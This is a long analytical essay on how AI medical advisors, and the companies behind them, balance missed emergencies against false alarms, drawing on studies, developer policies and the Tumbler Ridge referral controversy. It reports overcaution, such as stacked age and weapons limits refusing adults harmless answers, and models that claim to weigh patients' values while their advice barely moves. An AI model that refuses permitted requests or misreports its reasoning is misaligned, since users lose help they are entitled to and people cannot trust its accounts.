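The models' ability probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and colleagues' two larger models passed under one wording and their smaller ones under none. In the other study, GPT-5.4 followed stated ratios even with minimal reasoning. Reasoning also helps, since GPT-5-mini followed the ratios when it reasoned but hardly responded to them when it didn't. Liu and colleagues tested older models and allowed no reasoning, so we would expect poor results based on the other study.

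But ability and reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because capable models with reasoning did worse on other tasks. In Yamin, Tang and colleagues' diagnosis study, GPT-5 moved away from the requested ratio in 12.5% of the settings tested with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The models in that study had a third option, to defer, and some deferred almost every time unless the prompt included a probability. Giving a model back its own probability changed the ratio its decisions implied.

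*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models exam questions that they could answer or decline. A right answer earned 1 point, and the penalty for a wrong one ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. They may have learned this from ordinary exams and benchmarks, which don't penalize wrong guesses.

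Wording matters for the older models, because changing it reversed the effect of the same ratio on the same patients. Yamin and colleagues' stronger models responded similarly to a ratio and to a cutoff, but both prompts stated the rule in numbers and told the model to apply it. Nobody has yet varied size, reasoning, task and wording one at a time. A simple first step would be to try Liu and colleagues' three wordings on the triage cases with the newer models. Until those tests are done, an organisation that wants to state a ratio should test its own wording on its own kind of cases.

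### An external cutoff

Software outside the model can apply the cutoff instead. It prompts the model for a probability, compares it with a fixed cutoff, and then instructs the model which recommendation to give. Yamin and colleagues suggest fitting the cutoff to local cases. Clinicians review a sample of cases and decide which were emergencies, the hospital chooses a cost ratio, and a program finds the cutoff with the lowest total cost of errors.

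This partly corrects for poor calibration. If emergencies start at 30% on the model's scale, the program will find a cutoff near 30% even if no one knows why. The correction works only while the model ranks patients well and its probabilities keep the same relationship to real outcomes, so the hospital has to find the cutoff again when its patients or the model change.

The "modest sample" of cases that Yamin and colleagues think would be enough is probably too small for a hospital that cares mainly about missed emergencies. If 200 reviewed cases include 20 emergencies and the chosen cutoff catches 18 of them, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. In their demonstration, they also chose and scored each cutoff on the same cases, which makes the results look better than they would be on new patients.

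In Wang and colleagues' exam results, applying the correct external cutoff to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence raised its average score from −0.54 to −0.09 when the penalty was at least 10 points. A model that never answered would have scored zero. On the hardest questions, the external cutoff improved the scores of all ten models, but all ten still scored below zero because they were so overconfident that even the correct cutoff let too many wrong answers through.

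### Training rewards and grading rubrics

Developers can also build a cost ratio into a model during training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes models trained with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining to answer, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Models trained with different penalties differed in how cautious they were on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions.

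A model trained for one penalty is hard to adjust afterwards. A hospital and a rural clinic that wanted different ratios would need two models, or one model trained to follow whatever ratio it is given. A single model would be more convenient, but this approach has worked less well so far. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained for a single penalty did better than one trained to adapt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained with a different stated threshold in each question failed to adapt its caution to the threshold. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a single model to respond to an adjustable risk setting, but they were trying to prevent harmful text, not to give medical advice.

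Developers may choose error penalties for reasons that have little to do with how harmful anyone thinks each error is. *CRS-Triage* (2026), which describes a system for sorting emergency patients, tested several ratios of the undertriage penalty to the overtriage penalty. Higher ratios reduced undertriage and increased overtriage. It settled on a ratio of 3 because this gave a practical balance between undertriage, overtriage and overall performance on its two datasets. A hospital that installed the system would be accepting that ratio.

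Grading rubrics can hide the ratio further. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026), a computer generates many versions of a triage program and keeps the ones with the best scores. The score is:

0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × share of emergencies recognised.

Suppose there are n test cases and a share e of them are emergencies. A false alarm lowers accuracy by 1/n, which lowers the score by 0.85/n. A missed emergency lowers the score by the same amount plus 0.15/(e × n), because the program recognises one fewer emergency. Dividing the second loss by the first gives a cost ratio of 1 + 0.18/e. A miss therefore counts 1.4 times as much as a false alarm if half the test cases are emergencies, 2.8 times as much if 10% are, and about 19 times as much if 1% are. The developers justified the formula by saying that missing an emergency is much riskier than a false alarm, but the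 cost ratio depends on the share of emergencies in their test.

### Confidence targets

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling models how a test will penalise mistakes. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence target. At a target of 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure expects to gain 0.9 points and lose 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 by answering. Answering therefore raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% confident.

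The same scheme could govern reassurance. Suppose advice to wait earns 1 point when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, and sending the person to hospital earns nothing. The model should then reassure someone only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that they are safe, which is the rule for a cost ratio of 10. For this to work, the alternative to reassurance has to be a referral, because someone with a clot in the lung who is told "I don't know" may stay at home, whereas the same answer to a history question may be harmless.

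Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the penalties on real harms, because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept arbitrary or even random targets, as long as each question includes its own. They aim to train and test models that can follow any target, which leaves the choice of target to someone else.

The later version of the proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Unlike the models in Wang and colleagues' study, all four declined to answer more often as the stated confidence target rose. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also point out that users rarely state a confidence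 target, so an advisor would still need to get one from somewhere else.

### A question before the advice

An advisor can ask the user instead. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system with no stated priorities should either ask about them or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. Most people could not state their cost ratio, but they might answer "If there were a 1 in 20 chance that this was dangerous, would you want to go to hospital tonight?" A yes implies a ratio of at least 19. The advisor could then ask about 1 in 100 or 1 in 5 to narrow the range.

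Asking users about the ratio is different from asking about another symptom, which changes the probability but not the ratio. The advisor still needs one of the other methods to apply the user's answer to its advice. If its model barely responds to stated ratios, users would only appear to have a choice.

### Who controls each method, and how to check it

| Method | Who controls the ratio | How an outsider could check it |
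|---|---|---|
| Ratio stated in the prompt | Whoever writes the advisor's instructions | Read the instructions, then fit the ratio that its decisions imply |
| External cutoff | Whoever runs the software around the model | Read the number, then rerun the reviewed cases |
| Training reward or rubric | The developer | Calculate the ratio from the published scoring and mix of cases, then fit the ratio that the decisions imply |
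| Confidence target | Whoever sets the target, if the developer has trained the model to follow it | Count how many reassurances are wrong (at most 9% for a 91% target) |
| Question before advice | The user, within the choices that the operator offers | Enter the same symptoms with different answers and see whether the advice changes |

An external cutoff is the easiest to inspect because it is a single number that the model can't reinterpret. A training reward is the hardest to inspect because a developer can keep it secret, and users can't change it. An outsider can still test any of these advisors by asking it for probabilities and decisions separately. Yamin and colleagues have published their code and the models' answers, so others can repeat the analysis or apply it to new cases.

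Such a test has to use the product patients use, including its hidden instructions, and someone has to repeat it after each update. To settle a dispute like the one over ChatGPT Health, a regulator or hospital would need the company to keep old versions available for testing, or at least to record the probability, the cutoff and the advice in each case.

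## The case for letting the person who asks decide

Someone who asks an AI advisor about their breathing at two in the morning is the person who may die at home or waste a night in a waiting room. This gives them an obvious claim to decide how the advisor weighs those outcomes. In 2022 three philosophers, Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski, and the imaging researcher Abhinav Jha defended a similar claim about AI that reads medical scans. Their argument has five steps:

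1. The software estimates a probability of disease, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which it recommends further action.
2. Choosing the cutoff means weighing the harm of a missed disease against the harm of a false alarm, which is a value judgement.
3. Patients differ in how they weigh those harms and in how they feel about taking risks.
4. A programmer who builds in one cutoff for everybody ignores these differences, and so fails to respect patients' autonomy.
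5. The cutoff should therefore follow the values of the patient it affects.

Even guidelines that doctors write for all patients can look too uniform. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls it curious that one medical threshold doesn't vary with a patient's age or other illnesses, which may change how much harm each error does.

The conclusion also requires that the decision belong to the patient, a premise the list leaves out. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightly theirs. Having a biopsy is clearly the patient's choice, but taking a place in a crowded emergency department is less clearly so, because other patients need it too.

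### The questionnaire and the doctor

Birch and colleagues propose that patients fill in a questionnaire at or before a scan, much as financial advisers ask investors how much risk they can stand. The questionnaire would cover false alarms, missed disease, overtreatment and the value of extra years in good or poor health. Patients could override their usual answers, for example if they normally dislike unnecessary tests but want to be careful this time. Patients with no preference would get a sensible default.

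The doctor could then see the software's probability next to the patient's answers and make a recommendation. Or the software could combine the two into a tailored recommendation for the doctor to accept or overturn. Birch and colleagues had doubts about tailoring the advice without a doctor, because patients didn't seem to want it. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an account from the institute where Creel was a fellow, describes patient focus groups that rejected leaving the doctor out. The original commentary instead mentions a survey of American patient-advocacy groups. Most respondents accepted AI only if a human also read the scan. Most also worried that a person or program would hide how uncertain a result was, or deal with the uncertainty without considering their values.

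Birch and colleagues had doubts about a home advisor that followed its user's values, objecting at the time that it would undermine trust. Millions of people now consult chatbots without a doctor, but using a chatbot when the surgery is shut is different from preferring it to a doctor. A doctor can also notice that a patient has misunderstood the questionnaire.

The answers are hard to turn into a cutoff. Stanford HAI suggests software might use 90% or higher for a patient who wants to avoid treatment. By the formula F/(F + M), a 90% cutoff means an unnecessary procedure is nine times as bad as a missed disease. Someone whose priority is, in Creel's words, "keep me out of the hospital" is unlikely to mean that. Strong agreement with a statement about risk doesn't correspond to any particular ratio. A numerical question, like the earlier one about a 1 in 20 chance of danger, gives much better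 information.

### How far people differ

Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000), in *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, asked 479 American women how many false positives they would accept for each life that breast screening saved. The researchers put the real number between 30 and 200, but 63% of the women would accept 500 or more, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Experience didn't seem to reduce this tolerance, since 39% of the 76 women who had had a false positive would accept 10,000 or more. Almost all the respondents were white, and they were richer and better educated than American women in general.

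False positives per life saved must be converted to false positives per cancer found to serve as a cost ratio, because most missed cancers don't lead to a death that screening would have prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that screening saves one life for every ten cancers it finds. A limit of 500 false positives per life saved then means 50 per cancer, which gives a risk cutoff of about 2%. A limit of 10,000 means 1,000 per cancer, which gives a cutoff of 0.1%. These limits differ twentyfold, but two women who hold them need different advice only when the risk is between 0.1% and 2%. Both would also accept the screening programme as it is. Large differences in values therefore don't always make a single cutoff wrong.

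*People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening* (Van den Bruel, Jones and colleagues, 2015) found an even wider spread among 1,000 British adults asked about overdetection, which means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or an early death. Overdetection is usually worse than a false positive because it leads to treatment. Depending on the cancer and the benefit of screening, 4–7% of people would accept no overdetection, and 7–14% would accept it for everyone screened.

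Real emergency patients can want less caution than their doctors, even though these answers might suggest that most people want an extremely cautious advisor. *The Fast and the Furious* describes a trial at one hospital in which low-risk patients with chest pain saw a diagram of their own risk and discussed the options. The share who chose admission for further tests was 19 percentage points lower than among patients who received usual care (plausible range 6 to 31).

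People also differ in their general attitude to health care. In *Medical Maximizing Preferences and Beliefs About Cancer Among US Adults*, a quarter of respondents were "medical maximizers", who tend to prefer more care. *Are health risk attitude and general risk attitude associated with healthcare utilization*, a German study of 1,823 people, found that those more willing to take risks used less health care.

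Some of these preferences may rest on factual mistakes. *Preferences for More or Less Health Care and Association With Health Literacy* found that Australian men who wanted more care understood overdiagnosis less well and were less likely to make an informed choice about prostate screening. An advisor that adopted their preference without explaining the harms of testing could be acting on a misunderstanding.

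### Five hard cases

Someone too ill to answer still has values, but the advisor can't ask about them. Answers they gave when they were healthier would help. If there are none, the advisor could follow a principle that Thoma describes and the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended: when choosing for someone whose attitude to risk is unknown, act on the most cautious reasonable attitude. For the breathless person, that means the lowest reasonable cutoff. Silence is also evidence about the illness, so if someone stops replying halfway through a conversation about breathlessness, the advisor should probably raise its estimate of the probability of danger.

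A parent asking about a child is choosing for someone else. The parent bears much of the burden of a false alarm, but a false reassurance endangers the child. If a man would accept a 15% risk with his own chest pain, that is no reason for the advisor to accept the same risk for his baby. Parents can help by describing how the child normally behaves and how hard the journey would be, but respect for the parent's autonomy doesn't justify a high cutoff for the child.

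When the patient is an adult, the advisor can suggest asking them what they want. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who consulted ChatGPT after her mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother checked her blood pressure and went to hospital. This is a company's success story, but it illustrates how a relative's guess about the cause can be confused with the patient's wishes.

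Someone who minimises their symptoms causes a similar confusion. "It's probably nothing" may mean that they accept the risk or that they have underestimated it. Suppose a man's real risk is 12%, but he leaves out details and the advisor estimates 6%. If he thinks a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a wasted trip, his cutoff for seeking care is 10%, and the advisor will tell him to stay at home when his own values favour going. If the advisor also treats his casual tone as a preference for waiting and raises the cutoff, it discounts the danger twice. The advisor should first ask concrete questions, such as whether he can finish a sentence without stopping for breath.

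Health anxiety makes it harder to say which of a person's wishes should count. Suppose a woman has set a cutoff of 0.1% risk for being sent to hospital. If she asks about a racing heart ten times a month, and her estimated risk is 0.5% each time, the advisor will send her every time. On a calm day she might say she wants fewer trips. The override that Birch and colleagues propose would let her choose more caution on a particular night, but fear makes people want that every night. She could decide on a calm day how far she may move the cutoff when she is frightened. The advisor shouldn't lower its estimate just because she is anxious, since anxious people also have heart attacks.

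A false alarm does more harm to someone who fears the bill, so their cutoff is higher. If the advisor followed each person's preferences, then at a 5% risk it might send a well-insured person to hospital and tell an uninsured person with the same values to wait. Unequal access to care would then lead to unequal medical advice, and the uninsured person might take "wait" to mean that the symptoms are harmless. The advisor should say that the risk would normally justify a visit, and then help with the cost. For instance, it could tell an American user that emergency departments have to examine people who can't pay.

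### Do people have a ratio to report?

People's preferences between the two errors can depend on how a researcher asks about them. In a survey by Van den Bruel and colleagues, respondents could accept anything from 0 to 1,000 cases of overdetection per 1,000 people screened. For the smaller benefit, their typical answers were 112 to 150 cases for each life saved. The typical answer was 1 in an earlier survey that capped the answer at 100 and offered seven ranges, most of them low.

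The answers were also inconsistent within the newer survey. When breast screening prevented one death per 1,000 women, the median woman accepted 150 cases of overdetection. When it prevented five deaths, the median was 314, or about 63 per death, rather than the 750 that a fixed ratio would give.

Some surveys ask about only one of the errors. *Public preferences for using quantitative faecal immunochemical test versus colonoscopy* concludes that doctors should use a low cutoff for referring patients with bowel symptoms, because people want the test to miss no more cancers than a colonoscopy would. The choices offered in the survey focused on missed cancers, and the researchers recommend varying the false-alarm rate in the next study. Answers to hypothetical questions may also differ from real choices, as *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* warns about its own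 survey of Australian women.

Defenders of personal choice can rightly reply that developers and doctors are open to framing effects too, but a panel has time to work through several framings, and a frightened person at night doesn't. A better reply is that the advisor could test each answer by asking first about a 1 in 20 chance of danger and then about 20 people with the same symptoms, 19 of whom would make the trip for nothing. If the answers agree, they are reasonable grounds for changing the default, but if they conflict, the advisor has little reason to change it.

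Even a stable answer is useful only if it changes the advice. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two patient cases with added statements of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. Every response included a claim to have taken these values into account, but on average the recommendations moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. For three of the four models, the recommendations sometimes failed to move in the expected direction. Requiring one model to list the patient's values first didn't help. This evidence is limited because the study used only two cases and the models rated their own recommendations.

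### When there is no time to ask

Someone who may be having a heart attack doesn't have time for a ten-question form, but a single question may be enough. *Eliciting Medical Maximizing-Minimizing Preferences with a Single Question* (Scherer and Zikmund-Fisher, 2020) presents one for situations where the usual ten-item scale is too long. It measures a general preference for more or less care, so the advisor would still have to translate the answer into a cutoff.

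The advisor can also skip the question when the answer wouldn't change its advice. Suppose that nearly all reasonable cutoffs are between 1% and 17%. At an estimated risk of 60%, the advisor should send the person to hospital immediately, because only someone who thought a wasted trip was worse than a missed emergency would want to wait. At 0.2%, it can reassure them without asking. Asking is worth the delay only for risks between these extremes, and even then the advisor can start with the warning signs that would mean going at once. So although time pressure is a strong objection to a long interview, it is a weak objection to letting the person decide.

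### False alarms that other people pay for

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions each day. Axios published the figure in *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) on 5 January, two days before ChatGPT Health launched, so it refers to the ordinary chatbot. Mount Sinai, however, later gave it as the figure for the new product.

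If the chatbot wrongly sent 1% of these people to an emergency department and they all went, they would make 400,000 unnecessary visits a day, which is very roughly the total that American emergency departments receive now. This comparison overstates the effect on American hospitals because many of the users live elsewhere. The next table shows the effect for three assumed shares of users living in the United States.

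| American share of users | Unnecessary visits a day in the US | Increase in US visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 5% |
| 15% | 60,000 | 15% |
| 25% | 100,000 | 25% |

Many health questions have nothing to do with emergencies. OpenAI's examples include insurance claims and bills. But if one user in ten asked about a new symptom, and the chatbot raised a false alarm for 10% of them, 1% of all users would get a false alarm. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health gave false alarms in about 10% of non-emergencies, and several other models gave more. Some people would ignore the advice, and others would have gone to hospital anyway. Correct reassurance would also keep some people away, so the increase in visits could be much smaller than the table suggests, or visits could even fall.

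A small increase in visits can lengthen waits a great deal in a department that is nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. If a department is running at 90% and visits rise by 5%, u becomes 94.5% and the average wait nearly doubles. Triage would protect most of the sickest patients from the delay, but not those whose emergencies the staff failed to spot.

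A user's own weighing of the two errors leaves out these patients. Suppose a woman thinks a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip, so she would go if her risk were above 1%. Suppose also that one visit in 50 delays another patient and does as much harm as a missed emergency. If a wasted trip counts as 1 point of harm, each visit does an average of 2 points of harm to others. Counting everyone's harm, she should go only if her risk is above about 3%, so at 2% she should stay at home even though she would go by her own values.

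Letting users choose their own cutoff would cause only some of the false alarms, because an advisor with a fixed cutoff causes them too. The invented advisor from the breathlessness example gives 180 false alarms per 1,000 people at a cutoff of 10% and 450 at 3%. If a quarter of users chose 3% and the rest kept 10%, false alarms would rise from 180 to about 248 and false reassurances would fall from 20 to about 16. Whether this is acceptable depends on how full the hospitals are.

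Users might want a limit themselves. Thoma describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, in which each owner may choose a selfish setting even though all of them would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. A patient may likewise want a very low cutoff but not want to wait behind hundreds of people who chose the same, so a common limit could serve the patient's own interests.

Thoma also raises a problem that occurs when nobody's choice affects anyone else. Many people would rather save one life for certain than take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 such choices, the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky one saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of doing worse. An advisor can face the same problem. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 5% chance of an emergency and think a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a wasted trip, but still want to make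 the trip because they hate gambling with their lives. If a wasted trip counts as one point of harm, sending them all causes 950 points on average, and telling them all to wait causes 500.

No user experiences the total that a developer sees. Thoma finds serious drawbacks in designing for either the individual or the total. When the burden of users' caution falls only on themselves, there is a good case for letting them choose to be cautious, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. The case is much weaker when part of the burden falls on other patients.

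### Personal choice within limits

A compromise is to let users move the cutoff within a fixed range. An advisor might have a default of 5% and allow any cutoff from 2% to 10%. A user who chose 2% would be treating a false reassurance as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who chose 10% would be treating it as 9 times as bad.

| Estimated risk | Advice |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | Go now, whatever the user prefers |
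| 2% to 10% | Follow the user's cutoff, or 5% if they have no preference |
| Below 2% | Wait, and watch for named warning signs |

For someone too ill to answer, the advisor would use a cutoff of 2%. For a child, it could let a parent lower the cutoff from 5% but not raise it.

The 10% limit protects users from answers they didn't mean, and the 2% limit protects other patients. The case for the 2% limit therefore depends on how crowded hospitals are, and whoever runs the advisor could lower that limit where hospitals have plenty of room. Crowding is a much weaker reason to change the 10% limit, because raising it would leave people at high risk waiting at home.

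These limits restrict only the advice, so someone with a 15% risk can still stay at home and someone with a 1% risk can still go to hospital. A fixed range restricts the user much less than a rule about who may receive care. But people can disagree with advice sensibly only if they know what it is based on, so the advisor should give its estimated risk, as Jeffrey wanted, along with the cutoff it applied. A worried person who is told "Your risk is about 4%, and we normally advise going at 5%" can still decide to go.

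Someone other than the user still has to choose the 2%, 5% and 10% settings. The 5% setting probably matters most, because people often keep the default.

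## The case for letting developers and deploying organisations decide

Developers already choose the balance between the two errors, because a model's default weighting of them shapes its advice until somebody overrides it. Defaults differ between models, so two people with the same symptoms can get opposite advice from different chatbots. The deploying organisation, such as a hospital or a chain of clinics, can then change the balance through its instructions and settings.

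### What developers have published about the two errors

OpenAI has been most open about its choices for teenagers. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their ChatGPT account to their child's. If the software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents, unless the parents have opted out. The company accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts would be false, but wrote that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

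That implies a cost ratio above 1 but doesn't show how far above. The announcement also doesn't discuss how a false alert might affect the teenager. A teenager who has written about a violent father could be in more danger after OpenAI emails that father. Other teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know it can report them. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

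OpenAI made a similar choice about age. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that ChatGPT will treat users as under 18 "if there is doubt" about whether they are adults. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) calls this the "safer route". Adults whom the system misjudges can prove their age, which in some cases may mean showing identification. Altman called this a privacy compromise worth making and accepted that not everyone would agree.

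The published phrase "not confident" doesn't specify how likely it must be that a user is a minor before ChatGPT treats them as one. If the cutoff is 5%, OpenAI is treating a missed minor as 19 times as bad as an adult mistaken for one. If the cutoff is 40%, the ratio is only 1.5.

The errors can also add up. In autumn 2026 OpenAI tightened its limits on what it tells under-18s about weapons. According to *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026), the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager could therefore be denied an answer to a harmless question because the settings for age and weapons are both cautious.

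OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models' general behaviour, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. Its announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Two of the five values, minimising harm and strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, can conflict when someone with a 5% risk would rather stay at home.

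Worked examples could show how to resolve such conflicts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The ChatGPT Health test likewise gave no guidance on borderline patients, because it accepted either answer for them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats excess caution as a real problem, such as refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms or adding needless caveats. It also requires Claude to direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has instructed. This minimum is useful because a hospital or insurer can't switch it off to save money. But almost any symptom carries some risk to life, so somebody still has to decide whether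 the rule applies at a risk of 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

### OpenAI's bar for calling the police

A company that finds violent conversations on its service also needs a cutoff for calling the police, although here the company acts instead of advising the user. If the cutoff is too high, the company will miss people who go on to attack someone, and if it is too low, police will question people who were writing fiction or venting. OpenAI's cutoff became a public controversy in 2026.

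In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user in British Columbia, and staff reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that this was because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and finally herself.

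The decision seems to have been close. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in how people see the case. According to DW, Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

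Accounts differ on when OpenAI changed its criteria for alerting police. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes more flexible criteria as a change OpenAI was planning. But O'Leary's letter of 26 February puts the change "several months ago", which Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* also reports. If the letter is right, OpenAI had probably loosened the criteria before the shooting, then disclosed the change and promised to go further afterwards.

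| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and does not refer it |
| "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | OpenAI makes its referral criteria more flexible |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells Canada that it would now refer such an account |
| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes a description of its current policy |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI reports more than 200 referrals in three months |

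O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. But the company had already discovered the account months before the attack, and still had a record of banning it. Her letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its cutoff for serious violence could also apply the new cutoff to recent cases, and doing so may matter more than the exact level it chooses.

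The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released her name. Changing the referral bar could not have helped with conversations that the company hadn't connected to her. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds, which matter because staff see only the conversations that the software flags.

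The published wording of the bar has barely changed. Edelson quotes the earlier policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports an earlier statement that reviewers could contact the police about an imminent threat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The important difference is in the evidence required. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, so an account that fell short of the earlier bar can now meet it.

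One terrible miss can't show whether the looser bar was the right choice, because any bar above zero will miss somebody. An invented example shows what one would need to know. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners will attack someone. Under the old bar, OpenAI refers 100 accounts, including three of the ten. Under the looser bar, it refers 600, including six. The change adds 497 referrals of people who would have done nothing, or about 166 for each extra attacker referred. If the police can stop only one attacker in three, that becomes about 500 for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a school shooting, while others would want to know what happens to those 500 people.

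OpenAI has released little that would help. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company's October post gives no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. OpenAI asserts in the post that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports in support.

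One of them concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on what the man had typed but not ChatGPT's replies. His detention would have begun around 20 June, so this referral apparently came before the three months that the figure covers. Neither the total nor the news report shows whether it saved a child's life or cost an innocent man nearly two months of freedom.

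OpenAI has since added milder responses. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. These responses fall between doing nothing and calling the police, as a GP appointment falls between staying home and going to hospital. Wrongly ending a novelist's chat does much less harm than sending the police to the novelist's house, so the company can do it on weaker evidence. But milder responses shouldn't replace a police referral when the risk is high, because a banned user can still carry out an attack, as this one did.

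### What developers know, and how fast they can act

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they can see and fix problems that nobody else can. A hospital sees only its own patients, while a developer can look for patterns across millions of conversations. The developer can also rerun old cases on a new version of the model before releasing it.

Developers can also work quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's default model often responded poorly to people in distress. On 3 October the company released an update made with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, compared with a version from about seven weeks earlier. The American trauma panels took five years to produce one revision of their checklist and ten to produce the next.

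Developers can also address faults that changing a cutoff cannot fix. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, for example, appeared less reliably for people who had identified a suicide method. The developer could retrain the tool, while a hospital could only have switched it off or worked around it.

But the 65–80% measures how often the model met OpenAI's own standard. If that standard is too cautious or not cautious enough, the figure can improve while the balance between false reassurance and false alarm gets worse. Models also don't always follow their written policy. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, so roughly one answer in seven fell short.

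A larger gap in a developer's knowledge is what happens after the conversation. The developer may never learn that a breathless man died of a clot the night its chatbot told him to wait, or that a woman it sent to hospital had only a chest cold. It has enormous numbers of questions and answers but may have few of the outcomes it needs to calculate an error rate. A hospital that runs its own advisor can check its records to see who came back and in what condition.

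### Deploying organisations and local capacity

Hospitals and clinics also know how crowded they are, and so how much harm a false alarm does locally. A developer in California cannot easily tell how full the emergency departments in Nairobi or Leeds are on a given evening.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had this kind of local knowledge when it introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. The tool advises the clinician, not the patient, and it has three levels of alert:

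- **Green:** it has found no problem, and the clinician carries on.
- **Yellow:** there may be a problem, and the clinician chooses whether to read about it.
- **Red:** there may be a serious danger, and the clinician has to read the alert before continuing.

Grading the alerts means choosing two cutoffs. An unnecessary yellow alert takes only a glance, but an unnecessary red one interrupts a consultation. If that happens often, clinicians learn to click through without reading. Penda sensibly tuned the levels with its clinicians, since they would be the ones interrupted.

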